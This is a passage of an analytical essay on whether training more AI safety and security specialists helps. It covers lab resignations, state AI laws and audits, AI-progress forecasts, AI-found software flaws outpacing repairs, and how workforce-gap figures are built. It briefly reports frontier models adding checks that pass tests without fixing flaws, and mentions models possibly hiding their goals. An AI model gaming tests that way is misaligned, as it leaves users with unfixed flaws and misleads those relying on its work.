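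Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of work. He described people "individually giving up". A training programme that sent 14 excellent graduates to OpenAI that year would only have replaced the people who left. But some of those who left may have continued the same work elsewhere, in which case the field lost less than OpenAI did.

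### Leaving or staying

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) wrote that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of releasing the next model. He thinks shareholders, profits and rivalry constrain even chief executives who talk openly about the danger.

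Bengio concedes that there are good reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Only the company can give evaluators the deep access they need. If everyone who worries about safety left, the people who worry least would still be training the models.

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making models behave as intended, is the clearest example of someone who shares the fear but stays. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that it had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Staying makes sense if his team's work has a fair chance of producing such a plan, or of persuading the company to wait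 until one exists. If the company would go ahead regardless, his staying mostly lends it credibility.

People can also influence AI companies by leaving them. Coxon's resignation announcement had more than 115 million views within two days, and Anthropic's chief executive set out a plan for more cautious development soon afterwards. His resignation can't be the only reason for the plan, and later resignations will probably attract less attention. Readers took him seriously because he had been an insider, so this tactic depends on people joining these companies first.

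Training more specialists without giving them any formal power could reduce the informal power they have now. A threat to resign gives a specialist leverage when only a handful of people can do the job, but a company with 50 qualified applicants waiting can replace an objector with someone equally skilled and less likely to object.

Bengio's own letter partly supports the opposite view. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and wrote that the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. But he said LawZero and similar groups lack time and people. He has an obvious interest in recruiting, but an organisation with money and no shareholders may really be short of talent. However, he was appealing to experienced researchers at frontier developers, whom a training course can't produce quickly.

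### Laws that create demand and authority

Supporters of regulation reasonably answer this pessimism by pointing out that legislators can change the incentives, and three American states have begun to do so. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

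These laws should create jobs. A developer can't report an incident within 72 hours unless somebody is watching for incidents and can tell which ones are serious. Whistleblower protection gives employees some authority that doesn't depend on their manager's goodwill, and an audit requirement makes a company let in outsiders.

The penalties look small, though. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. In the earlier example, delaying the launch by a month cost $50 million, and the company's share of the expected harm was $20 million. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, launching would cost the company only $21 million, so it would still launch. Under a British-style maximum of 4% of turnover, a company with $10 billion in sales could face a fine of $400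 million. A one-in-ten chance of paying that would raise the expected cost of launching to $60 million, making the delay cheaper.

Fining companies for breaking their own promises could also encourage them to promise less. A framework under which a company "may consider" a pause is very hard to violate. Independent audits could help if auditors judged how well the safeguards work, in addition to checking that they follow the company's policy. Otherwise a company could pass every year with measures adopted mainly for show.

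### Would auditors become the bottleneck?

The number of auditors needed is probably modest. Suppose ten developers each need one audit a year, and each audit takes eight people three months. That is 20 full-time jobs, though it would take 80 people at once if every audit fell in the same quarter. Audits with three times the staff and twice the duration would take the work of 120 full-time people. These figures are invented, but with so few frontier developers it is hard to get a total in the thousands.

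Even 120 could be difficult to find by 2028. Chaver thinks at most half that many people work on her shortlisted problems, and auditors would need experience comparable to theirs. Many of the best candidates work for the companies that need auditing or hold shares in them. So for the first few years of the Illinois law, the binding constraint could well be the supply of experienced, independent auditors. Training would then be much more useful than it is now, provided it started before the deadline and produced people an audit firm could use. Beginners might also benefit, because an audit firm can give them routine checks to do under a senior colleague, and the field lacks that kind of supervised work.

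A law without the European exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator could fail differently, because hurried or underqualified auditors might sign off on systems they don't understand.

More auditors would ease that problem but could create another if developers choose and pay them. A private auditor, unlike a bank examiner who works for the state, wants the client to come back next year. A strict auditor who loses a client can still find work when auditors are scarce, but when they are plentiful, a developer can shop around for a lenient one unless the government decides who is qualified or assigns the auditors itself.

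## The case that AI is moving too fast for training to keep up

Illinois will need its first auditors of frontier developers in 2028. Some forecasters think that by then AI will be doing the work of the best human AI researchers. If they are right, many people who begin training now will qualify too late to matter. A separate argument is that an extra person may add little even if they qualify in time, because AI systems already do a lot of security and research work.

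### How long training takes, and how long there may be

Beginners usually need a degree or equivalent, then years of supervised work. In *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), the SANS Institute, a company that sells security training, says expert-level jobs require at least 15 years of experience.

AI models improve much faster than specialists can be trained. Language models found under 20% of the software flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). A student who began a two-year degree at the start of that period has not yet graduated. Developers also cannot delay the spread of these capabilities for long by restricting access to their best models, because models whose weights anyone can download trail the frontier by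 about four months, according to an estimate cited in Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, published its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

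Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

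The estimate is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Much of the data comes from tasks with clear answers, which a lot of safety work doesn't have. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

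Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extending the trend. A straight-line projection of recent progress gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and a projection based on staff estimates of how much AI raises their productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These methods rely heavily on evidence about one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

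The group's forecasts have missed in both directions, which is another reason for caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. They then erred the other way: less than three months before the November update, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as it had by then.

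A funder can assign probabilities to several dates instead of picking one. Suppose that training starts in January 2027, and that there is a 50% chance that human specialists stop making a difference at the end of 2027, a 30% chance at the end of 2030, and a 20% chance at the end of 2036. The table shows how many useful years of work each kind of training would then produce.

| Training (invented figures) | Useful years if the window closes at the end of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2036 | Expected useful years |
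|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer retrains for two months | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| One-year fellowship | 0 | 3 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Four-year degree | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.2 |

Even with these pessimistic odds, the degree has about a third of the value of the short course, but all of the degree's value comes from the slowest scenario. Some years may also matter more than others. If most of the danger falls in 2027, only the retrained engineer arrives in time to help. So the timing argument is strong against relying on long courses alone, but much weaker against training in general.

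### Whether AI replaces specialists

AI has changed security work but has not yet reduced demand for security workers. In the SANS Institute's survey of 947 security and hiring staff, 49% said AI had reduced the time their organisations spent on manual analysis, but only 16% reported cuts in headcount. Cisco found that the number of security job adverts in the G7 countries was 9.5% higher in the six months to March 2026 than in the same months a year earlier. The share asking for AI skills doubled to 28.5%.

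These adverts predate Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so they can't rule out that the latest models will replace workers. But they suggest that employers have so far wanted staff who can use AI, rather than AI to replace their staff.

Whether that lasts depends on which parts of the job AI can do. Software flaws are a good test. AI has made one part of that work, finding the flaws, much cheaper, so if extra specialists were going to become useless in any area, it should be this one.

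### Many more flaws, few more repairs

Security researchers and companies record publicly known flaws in a shared catalogue, where each entry is called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security firm, had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker showed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI caused most of the increase.

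Attackers exploit few of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4% and finds it steady, which means that when the number of flaws doubles, the number exploited doubles too. Google's count of exploited flaws is much lower but also rising. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

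Repairs have not kept up, at least in the work that outsiders can see. Anthropic works with partners to find flaws through Project Glasswing. It also reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and records the outcomes in a public ledger.

By 2 November there were 37,966 findings, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had listed 7,349 of them in the ledger, or 5,276 after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports. It had marked 217 of these as fixed, about 4% of the flaws it had reported. It had reported another 4,866 to maintainers without recording a fix and had yet to report the remaining 193.

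The gap is also growing. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

VulnCheck goes too far in calling this a "staggering failure". Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 catalogue entries to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Some of those partners have started patching much faster. Anthropic reported in an early update on the project that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches.

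Large companies with paid engineers who know the code can fix the flaws on a list they are given. Open-source projects get the same kind of list, but many of them depend on a few volunteers.

### Why cheap finding makes other people more valuable

Someone has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, decide how urgent it is, and repair it without breaking anything else. By October, Anthropic's models had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. The company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for every report, leaving the checking to them.

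The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 published so far, VulnCheck counted 19 that were not vulnerabilities, six of low severity and nine still awaiting assessment. Curl is only one project, and an unusually well-examined one, but even a wrong report takes up a knowledgeable person's time.

Suppose a project's staff can find 20 flaws, check 50 and repair 40 in a month (invented figures). They repair only the 20 they find, so another repair engineer would have nothing to do. Then an AI tool starts delivering 2,000 reports a month. If all the reports are correct, the staff repair 40 flaws a month. Because the tool finds more flaws than they can repair, adding an engineer who can repair ten more would now raise the total to 50.

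But if three-quarters of the reports are wrong, as with those curl has finished assessing, the team will find only 12 or 13 real flaws in 50 checks. It would repair fewer flaws than it did before it had the tool, unless it ignored some of the reports. With that many wrong reports, the project needs people to check reports more than it needs people to repair flaws.

Good judgement about priorities helps even more. At VulnCheck's rate of 1.4%, attackers will exploit about 14 of every 1,000 flaws. A team that can repair only 100 of the 1,000, and picks them at random, will fix one or two of those 14 on average. If a specialist can rank the flaws well enough to put ten of the 14 in the first 100, the same number of repairs will fix about seven times as many exploited flaws. Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that severity scores aren't enough to set these priorities, because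 teams also need to know what attackers are exploiting, which of their own systems are exposed and how much an attack would hurt the business. Much of that knowledge is specific to one organisation.

The effect would end if AI could check and repair flaws as reliably as it finds them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked two frontier models to repair six serious, complex flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved.

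Both models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that passed the tests without fixing the cause. The researchers concluded that skilled engineers who know the code still need to supervise the models. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, though, and newer models are now available. The CyberGym scores suggest that the low success rate may not last.

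AI might instead find most of the flaws in important software, or rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common kinds of error, and the queue would shrink. Or there might be no money for the repairs. Checkers become more valuable to society when AI makes flaws easier to find, but a volunteer project with no budget can't pay them.

Safety research may follow the same pattern, with more emphasis on checking. If AI produces a hundred proposals for making its successor safe, someone has to work out which are right, and they can't test a proposal the way they can test a security fix, by running the program to see whether the attack still works. An AI that beats human experts at this could still be untrustworthy, so its own assurance wouldn't settle whether a proposal is right. Lifland and colleagues, who expect such systems soon, think companies are not on track to make them share human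 goals. That leaves a role for people even if they can't outperform the model. But the role probably calls for a small number of very good researchers, so it is a weak argument for mass training.

### The loss of entry-level work

Automation may also stop beginners from learning to do this checking. Junior analysts in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, traditionally start by sorting through alerts, most of which are false alarms. Venables (2026), a former security chief at Google Cloud, argues in *AI and Challenges in Workforce Development* that this dull work teaches them what normal activity looks like, so that they later notice when something is wrong. He expects organisations to change from pyramids, with many juniors at the bottom, into diamonds with a larger middle.

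The SANS Institute's survey shows the start of such a change. Among organisations where AI was changing roles, 32% had reduced roles for security analysts, 26% for threat intelligence analysts (who study attackers) and 22% for incident responders. Of the organisations adding roles, 34% had filled posts for AI security specialists, but someone who has never investigated an incident will struggle to get one of these jobs.

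Cisco's report says that "the layer AI automates first is the layer where judgment was learned." This is plausible, but it still rests mostly on experience. The survey shows which jobs employers are cutting, not whether people who skip alert-sorting become worse senior analysts, and some of that work may have taught very little. AI might even teach beginners faster, by giving them a hundred carefully chosen incidents in the time it used to take to see five.

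Venables describes two professional services firms that were both automating junior work. One knew that this could damage its supply of future experts but did little about it, while the other saw it as an almost existential risk and set up new kinds of apprenticeship. He thinks the first may have a severe shortage of talent in three to five years. Firms have a strong incentive to copy the first, because training juniors costs money now and a rival can hire them away once they are good. But if every firm relies on hiring mid-level staff from rivals, no firm will train juniors to fill those roles.

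His prediction is also hard to reconcile with the forecasts for 2027. If AI replaces the best human researchers next year, a shortage of mid-level analysts in 2030 will hardly matter, and the shortage would matter only if there had been time to train people. Someone can worry about both, since nobody knows which future will arrive, but the two predictions can't be combined into a stronger case against training. The loss of junior work is a reason to train people differently.

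The proposed remedies mostly try to deliberately recreate what juniors used to learn by doing the work. Venables wants the tools that automate the work to also coach the people using them. The SANS Institute recommends mentoring juniors and rotating them through different jobs. Cisco suggests that employers publish a new route to senior posts, in which juniors supervise AI agents and investigate the cases the agents can't handle. It also suggests that colleges make students audit an agent's findings.

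That last idea fits the evidence on software flaws best, because organisations are short of capacity for checking. But a student can't spot a mistake in an agent's analysis of network traffic without knowing how to read the traffic, so courses have to keep some manual practice even after employers have automated that work. Most of these remedies also need time from senior staff, who are already scarce. None comes with a trial showing that it produces competent people faster.

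### Retraining people who already have the skills

The best reply to the timing argument is that most of the people who would be useful have already done the training that takes longest. 80,000 Hours tells experienced security professionals that they are closer to qualified than almost any beginner. On this view, they need only a few weeks to learn how AI models work and how people attack them, and could start before even the earliest of these forecasts comes true.

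Basic security skills don't go out of date with every model release. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group of AI developers, told the US Congress in June 2026 that new AI capabilities don't demand new security practices, and that familiar measures such as access controls and continuous monitoring remain central. *Cybersecurity education in the AI era* (Geller, 2026) reports that many of the weaknesses AI exploits are old ones, so the basics that colleges have taught for years are still valuable.

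"Weeks" is a hopeful estimate, and it fits some jobs much better than others. An engineer who already protects cloud servers could probably learn to protect servers that hold model weights fairly quickly. But Meserole himself says that AI agents fail in unpredictable ways that traditional security was never designed to handle, and that securing them is still an open research problem, so a short course can't teach people how to solve it. It also wouldn't teach a network engineer to judge whether a model is hiding its goals.

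Employers also have to release staff for training. In the SANS Institute's survey, 60% said their greatest barrier to training was a lack of time because of workload, and only 38% of organisations gave staff comprehensive training in AI security. The engineers best placed to retrain in a few weeks are often busy working through the growing queue of flaws.

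## Whether there is a shortage, and of whom

In 2024 ISC2, a membership body for security professionals, estimated that the world needed 4.8 million more of them. The British government's estimate for the UK at about the same time was 3,800. The first figure is nearly 90% of the existing global workforce, and the second is under 3% of the British one. The two estimates measure different things, since differences in staffing can't explain percentages that far apart. Neither estimate counts funded jobs that employers can't fill.

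### How to calculate a workforce gap

A workforce gap is an estimate of how many more workers employers need than they have. ISC2's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) gives this formula:

workforce gap = (demand over the next 12 months − current workforce) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

Demand here means the number of security staff that organisations say they want, whether or not they can pay for them. The table applies the formula to an invented country, first with the posts employers want and then with the posts they have funded.

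| Invented figures | Posts employers would like | Posts employers have funded |
|---|---|---|
| Demand over the next year | 140,000 | 106,000 |
| Current workforce | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Entering minus leaving | 12,000 − 4,000 = 8,000 | 12,000 − 4,000 = 8,000 |
| Workforce gap | 32,000 too few | 2,000 too many |

A funder who saw only the first column would train thousands of people for jobs that don't exist.

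ISC2 itself says that the gap is not an estimate of job openings, and that hiring freezes and layoffs don't affect it because organisations still need the same number of people. Layoffs could even widen the gap. If employers in the example dismissed 3,000 people and still wanted 140,000, the gap would rise to 35,000, unless the formula counted the dismissed staff as new entrants.

Something similar may have happened in 2024. A quarter of ISC2's respondents reported layoffs in their security departments. ISC2 estimates that the global workforce grew by only 0.1% that year, while the gap grew by 19%. In Europe, the workforce shrank slightly, but the gap was among the fastest-growing.

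The global figure also depends heavily on extrapolation. ISC2 builds an American estimate from survey answers, official business statistics and other sources, then uses it as the baseline for the rest of the world. If American managers exaggerate how many staff they need, the error carries over to other countries. ISC2 includes China and India in the gap but leaves them out of the workforce for lack of reliable data, so the 90% figure above is too high even on ISC2's own definition.

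The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) uses a narrower measure, the one-year shortfall in new entrants. It estimates that 9,100 people join the field each year: 6,000 graduates, 2,500 people with certificates or private training, and 600 apprentices. Employers had about 12,900 roles to fill, according to Learning People's *49% of UK businesses have a cyber security skills gap*, a training company's summary of the same research. The difference is the published gap of 3,800.

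The UK government's *Visual summary of key findings from the cyber security labour market survey* (2025) shows that gap falling after a post-pandemic boom, from 14,100 to 11,100 and then to 3,500, before levelling off. The number of graduates was rising while demand slowed. Because this measure falls when employers stop hiring, it is a better guide than ISC2's to whether another graduate will find work. But it treats every newcomer as able to fill any role, which employers don't do.

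### Why ISC2 stopped publishing its estimate

ISC2's estimate of the global shortage of cybersecurity workers was a headline figure for years. ITPro's *Global cyber security skills gap widens to three million* reported an early estimate of almost three million people, based on a survey of about 1,500. In 2025, ISC2 surveyed a record 16,029 people but did not publish an estimate.

ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) reports that respondents had begun to rank the need for critical skills above the need for more people. This is a skills gap, meaning that people already employed or applying lack needed abilities. A companion ISC2 article (2025) adds that hiring more people won't necessarily help if they lack the right skills.

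The decision doesn't mean the shortage has gone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Skills Shortages Trump Headcount as Critical Cyber Challenge* (2025), 19% of respondents to the 2025 survey still reported a significant shortage of staff. But 34% said they had the right number, up from 30%, and the share with too many doubled to 4%.

Lack of money explains much of the remaining shortage. In 2023 respondents' main explanation for shortages was that they couldn't find the right people, and by 2024 it was budget. When asked about skills shortages in 2025, 30% said they couldn't find people with the skills they needed, 29% said they lacked the budget to hire enough people, and another 10% said they could find the right people but not afford them. Training more people would directly help those who can't find the skills they need, but it would help the others only if it made specialists cheaper.

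### Are employers competing for staff?

Economists say there is a shortage when employers offer the going rate and still can't fill their jobs. Vacancies should then stay open longer, and employers should outbid each other, so that pay rises faster than in other occupations.

By this test the British market was cooling in 2024. Adverts for jobs that are mainly about security fell 33% that year to about 2,700 a month, the second annual fall in a row. The market had been much tighter a few years earlier. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2023* (2023) counted 160,035 adverts across all security-related jobs, up 30% in a year. Employers described 37% of their vacancies as hard to fill, down from 44% the year before.

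Pay rises don't suggest that employers in general are competing hard for staff either. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 20% of respondents had received no rise over the past year, 57% had received between 1% and 9%, and 20% had received more than 10%. The last group may mean that some employers were competing hard for particular people. The survey didn't compare these rises with those in other occupations, so this is weaker evidence than the adverts.

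ISC2 estimated that the security workforce in the US and Canada shrank by 2.7% in 2024. Employers seem more likely to have stopped paying for staff than to have been unable to find them, since 25% of respondents worldwide reported layoffs and 37% reported budget cuts.

Cisco's count of job adverts in the G7 countries was rising again by early 2026, but little of the growth was in junior roles. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports from the same research that roles with senior titles grew by 65% and junior ones by 5.9%.

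British beginners were already in a difficult position. The share of adverts open to people with less than a year's experience fell from 25% in 2022 to 17% in 2024. At 2,700 adverts a month, that is roughly 5,500 entry-level adverts a year for 9,100 newcomers. The comparison is crude because employers don't advertise every job, one advert can cover several posts, and some newcomers bring experience from other IT work. Still, only 15% of recruits at British security companies were starting their careers, and more than half already worked in security.

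The economist's test, though, measures only what employers will pay for. Even when the job market is slack, society could need many more specialists than companies have reason to hire. But in a slack market, a funder can't rely on employers to hire the people it trains.

Some of the need is also for help with basic security rather than for specialists. In the government's 2026 survey, 57% of British businesses were not confident about at least one of nine basic security tasks, up from 49% a year earlier (Heaton, 2026, *Nine basic security tasks*). The tasks included removing malware, which 38% were unsure about, and making backups, which 7% were unsure about. Among large businesses, only 24% were not confident about at least one task. A shop with five employees that can't set up a firewall needs software with safe default settings or a competent outside supplier, because it won't hire a security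 engineer.

### What SANS found and what it sells

*The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) is the full report on the SANS Institute's survey with GIAC, its certification arm. In the survey, 60% of organisations said gaps in their current team's skills were a greater challenge than being unable to hire enough people, and 40% said the reverse. Respondents had to pick one, so some of the 60% may also have been short of staff.

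The previous year's split was 52% to 48%, and SANS presents the change since then as an accelerating trend. But the 2025 survey had nearly 3,400 respondents (SANS, 2025) and the 2026 survey had 947, so the change may partly reflect who answered.

Another headline result looks less reliable. SANS reports that the share of organisations whose hiring was affected by regulation rose from 40% to 95% in a year. In a different question in the same survey, 38% said that no regulation had affected their hiring. Perhaps SANS asked the question behind the 95% only of organisations that had named a regulation. In that case the true share would be nearer 60%, which is still a large rise but much smaller than the one reported.

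Organisations found experienced staff harder to recruit than entry-level or junior staff. Asked which level was hardest to recruit, 4% said entry-level, 6% junior, 23% mid-level, 22% senior and 27% expert. Long vacancies, which are one sign of a real shortage, also became more common with seniority. Filling an entry-level post took six months or longer at 10% of organisations, compared with 20% for junior posts, 33% for mid-level posts and 55% for senior posts.

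When SANS asked organisations for the main obstacle to closing skills gaps, 36% said budget, 21% said lack of time, and only 17% said a lack of qualified candidates.

SANS sells security courses and certificates, so its advice that employers invest in the skills of their existing staff is also good marketing. ISC2 sells certificates too, and its old message about millions of missing workers suited that business as well as its new one about missing skills. Learning People used the government's figures to argue that the UK was in "dire need" of certified professionals. The government commissioned the British survey from the research firms Ipsos and Perspective Economics, so the survey isn't marketing for a course, but the government does have a policy to promote. In the foreword, the minister cites high demand for skilled people to justify a new training programme, although the report shows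 that job adverts fell by a third.

The surveys still have some value. SANS trains people, so it would benefit from reporting a shortage of beginners. Its finding that beginners are easy to recruit therefore deserves more trust than its headline about skills.

There are signs of a shortage in particular skills. The Irish Times' *The evolving cyber workforce and the gap between skills and demand*, an advertiser-supported report, cites an industry group's findings that 48% of Irish firms surveyed had open security roles and nearly 20% of roles took six months or longer to fill. In March 2026 the SANS Institute's research chief found more than 2,500 adverts for engineers who specialise in AI security, a job that hardly existed three years earlier.

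AI skills topped the list of needs in ISC2's 2025 survey, chosen by 41% of respondents, but the term covers several different skills. When ISC2 asked which AI skills mattered most, the most common answer was using AI to detect and respond to threats, at 42%, while 35% chose defending AI models from attack. A security team can badly need the first skill without wanting anyone who could protect the weights of a frontier model.

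In *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026), ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, says that hiring needs where AI and security meet remain uncertain, and that a bank and a hospital still describe these jobs very differently. ISC2 is nevertheless developing a certificate in AI security.

### Too few supervisors in AI safety

AI safety research has no equivalent of the UK's annual survey. The available headcounts are rough, such as Chaver's guess that 40 to 60 people work on infrastructure security. Interviews with employers are more informative about where the shortage is.

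MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees worked at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and grant-makers. Their main complaint was a lack of senior people who could supervise juniors. This shortage limits how fast even well-funded organisations can grow, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of the mentoring drops.

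This makes employers extremely selective. A bad hire would waste scarce supervision, so they look for people who need almost none. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from somebody they know who has worked with them. A promising beginner without such a connection may never get the chance to build one.

Besides the limits on supervision, internal headcount rules prevented some large organisations from taking more people even though they had the capacity. Frontier developers separate safety research from the work of building safety measures into products. They fill the second kind of job mostly by moving their own engineers across, since the work requires years of software experience and a knowledge of the company's systems that an outside course can't provide.

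Candidates mostly lacked abilities that people learn on the job. Technical employers wanted people who could navigate a large shared codebase and, above all, people with "research taste", the ability to judge without constant guidance which projects are worth doing. Employers in AI policy wanted government experience, because many technically strong candidates didn't know how agencies and legislatures make decisions.

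Employers' needs may also change while people are training. Most organisations hiring for technical work currently want researchers who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. Most also expect that within two years AI will do more of this work and people who can devise new lines of research will become more valuable. MATS did not formally check how accurate the predictions from its previous round of interviews, published in 2024, had been.

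MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. One person did all the interviews, and fewer of them covered policy. MATS also has an interest in the finding that fellowships are a crucial route to a job, and it ends the report by asking for donations. But MATS trains newcomers, so it gains nothing from telling donors that the field has trouble absorbing them. 80,000 Hours also describes the same imbalance between junior and senior people.

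### Hidden talent in consultancies

If the shortage is of experienced people, some may already be working in other industries. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, looked for them in IT consultancies. They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine-learning services, with about 3.27 million employees in total. They then used keywords and language models to rate LinkedIn profiles for signs of machine-learning research skill.

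Their central estimate was 1,121 people, or about one employee in 2,900, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. They detected nobody with these skills at 126 of the firms. Four-fifths of the estimated total worked at just 81 firms, so a funder would have to choose carefully.

The estimate is fragile because the skill is so rare. In tests on 585 profiles that people had also rated, the method correctly identified 79% of those with the skill and wrongly flagged 7.4% of those without it. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 240,000 of the 3.27 million employees, over 200 times the final estimate. The researchers' statistical model corrects for this using assumptions about how common such people are in consultancies, so the estimate depends heavily on those assumptions.

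In a check on well-known companies, the method estimated that Anthropic, with 2,000 employees, had nine machine-learning researchers, which Schons and colleagues call implausibly low. They blame assumptions designed for consultancies and the fact that no language model had read the individual profiles. No language model read profiles from the largest consultancies either, because the models' data left out firms with more than 50,000 employees. The 20 biggest firms account for 401 of the estimated 1,121 people, but the interval for those firms runs from 57 to 1,474.

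The researchers also tested whether firms could do the work. They approached 97 companies, including some from outside the list of consultancies. Twenty applied, and eight did a three-day trial in July and August 2025. They had to extend a method for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge so that it removed the knowledge in stages, and add the extended method to an existing set of tests. Three companies scored over 90% and earned a recommendation, two earned a conditional one, and three failed. Their prices ranged from nothing to $350 an hour.

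The trial shows that some firms outside the field can do demanding technical safety work at short notice. It can't show how many, because the eight companies applied and passed a selection process, so they aren't representative of all 403 companies. The trial also rated each company's team on only one well-specified task, and doing such a task is easier than deciding what to research.

Schons and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, eight times each. Every attempt scored between 30% and 40%, below the 50% needed for even a conditional recommendation. They concluded that good consultancies could do work that AI couldn't replace. That was a fair reading for those two models in 2025, but much stronger ones have come out since, so the result is no basis for choosing between consultants and AI in late 2026.

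The paper opens by saying that access to technical talent is the bottleneck for AI safety, but one of its findings suggests otherwise. Even the very capable consultancies wanted an outsider, such as a senior safety researcher, to decide what the project should achieve and direct the research. Hiring a thousand skilled consultants would therefore increase demand for the people MATS found to be scarcest. Coefficient Giving funded the study and also funds MATS, so the two pieces of evidence share a funder, although each was based on a different view of the problem.

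### Does training favour researchers too much?

Most full-time AI safety fellowships train researchers. Critics within the field argue that this leaves too few people to run organisations, work on policy or talk to the public. Someone who narrowly misses a place on a research programme might make an excellent government adviser but see no obvious way into that work. Organisations fill many of these jobs with former research fellows, who may be better suited to something else. A fellowship is also an easy way to prove commitment to the field, which can give former fellows an advantage over experienced managers even for management jobs.

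The MATS interviews partly support this. Employers reported growing demand for people who manage projects across organisations and turn technical findings into policy. Some of these people need government experience that a research fellowship doesn't provide.

But there are reasons for the bias. Technical people can learn to manage by gradually taking on more responsibility, whereas a manager with no technical background may never be able to judge which research matters. Weak trainees also do less harm in research, where they mostly waste a mentor's time, than in finance or operations, where they can do real damage to a small organisation. These arguments apply best to people who lead research teams. They are much less convincing for jobs such as advising a legislator or running an office, where the most relevant experience comes from outside research. For those jobs, recruiting experienced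 people and teaching them about AI safety is probably better than starting with a research fellowship.

### How many beginners the field can absorb

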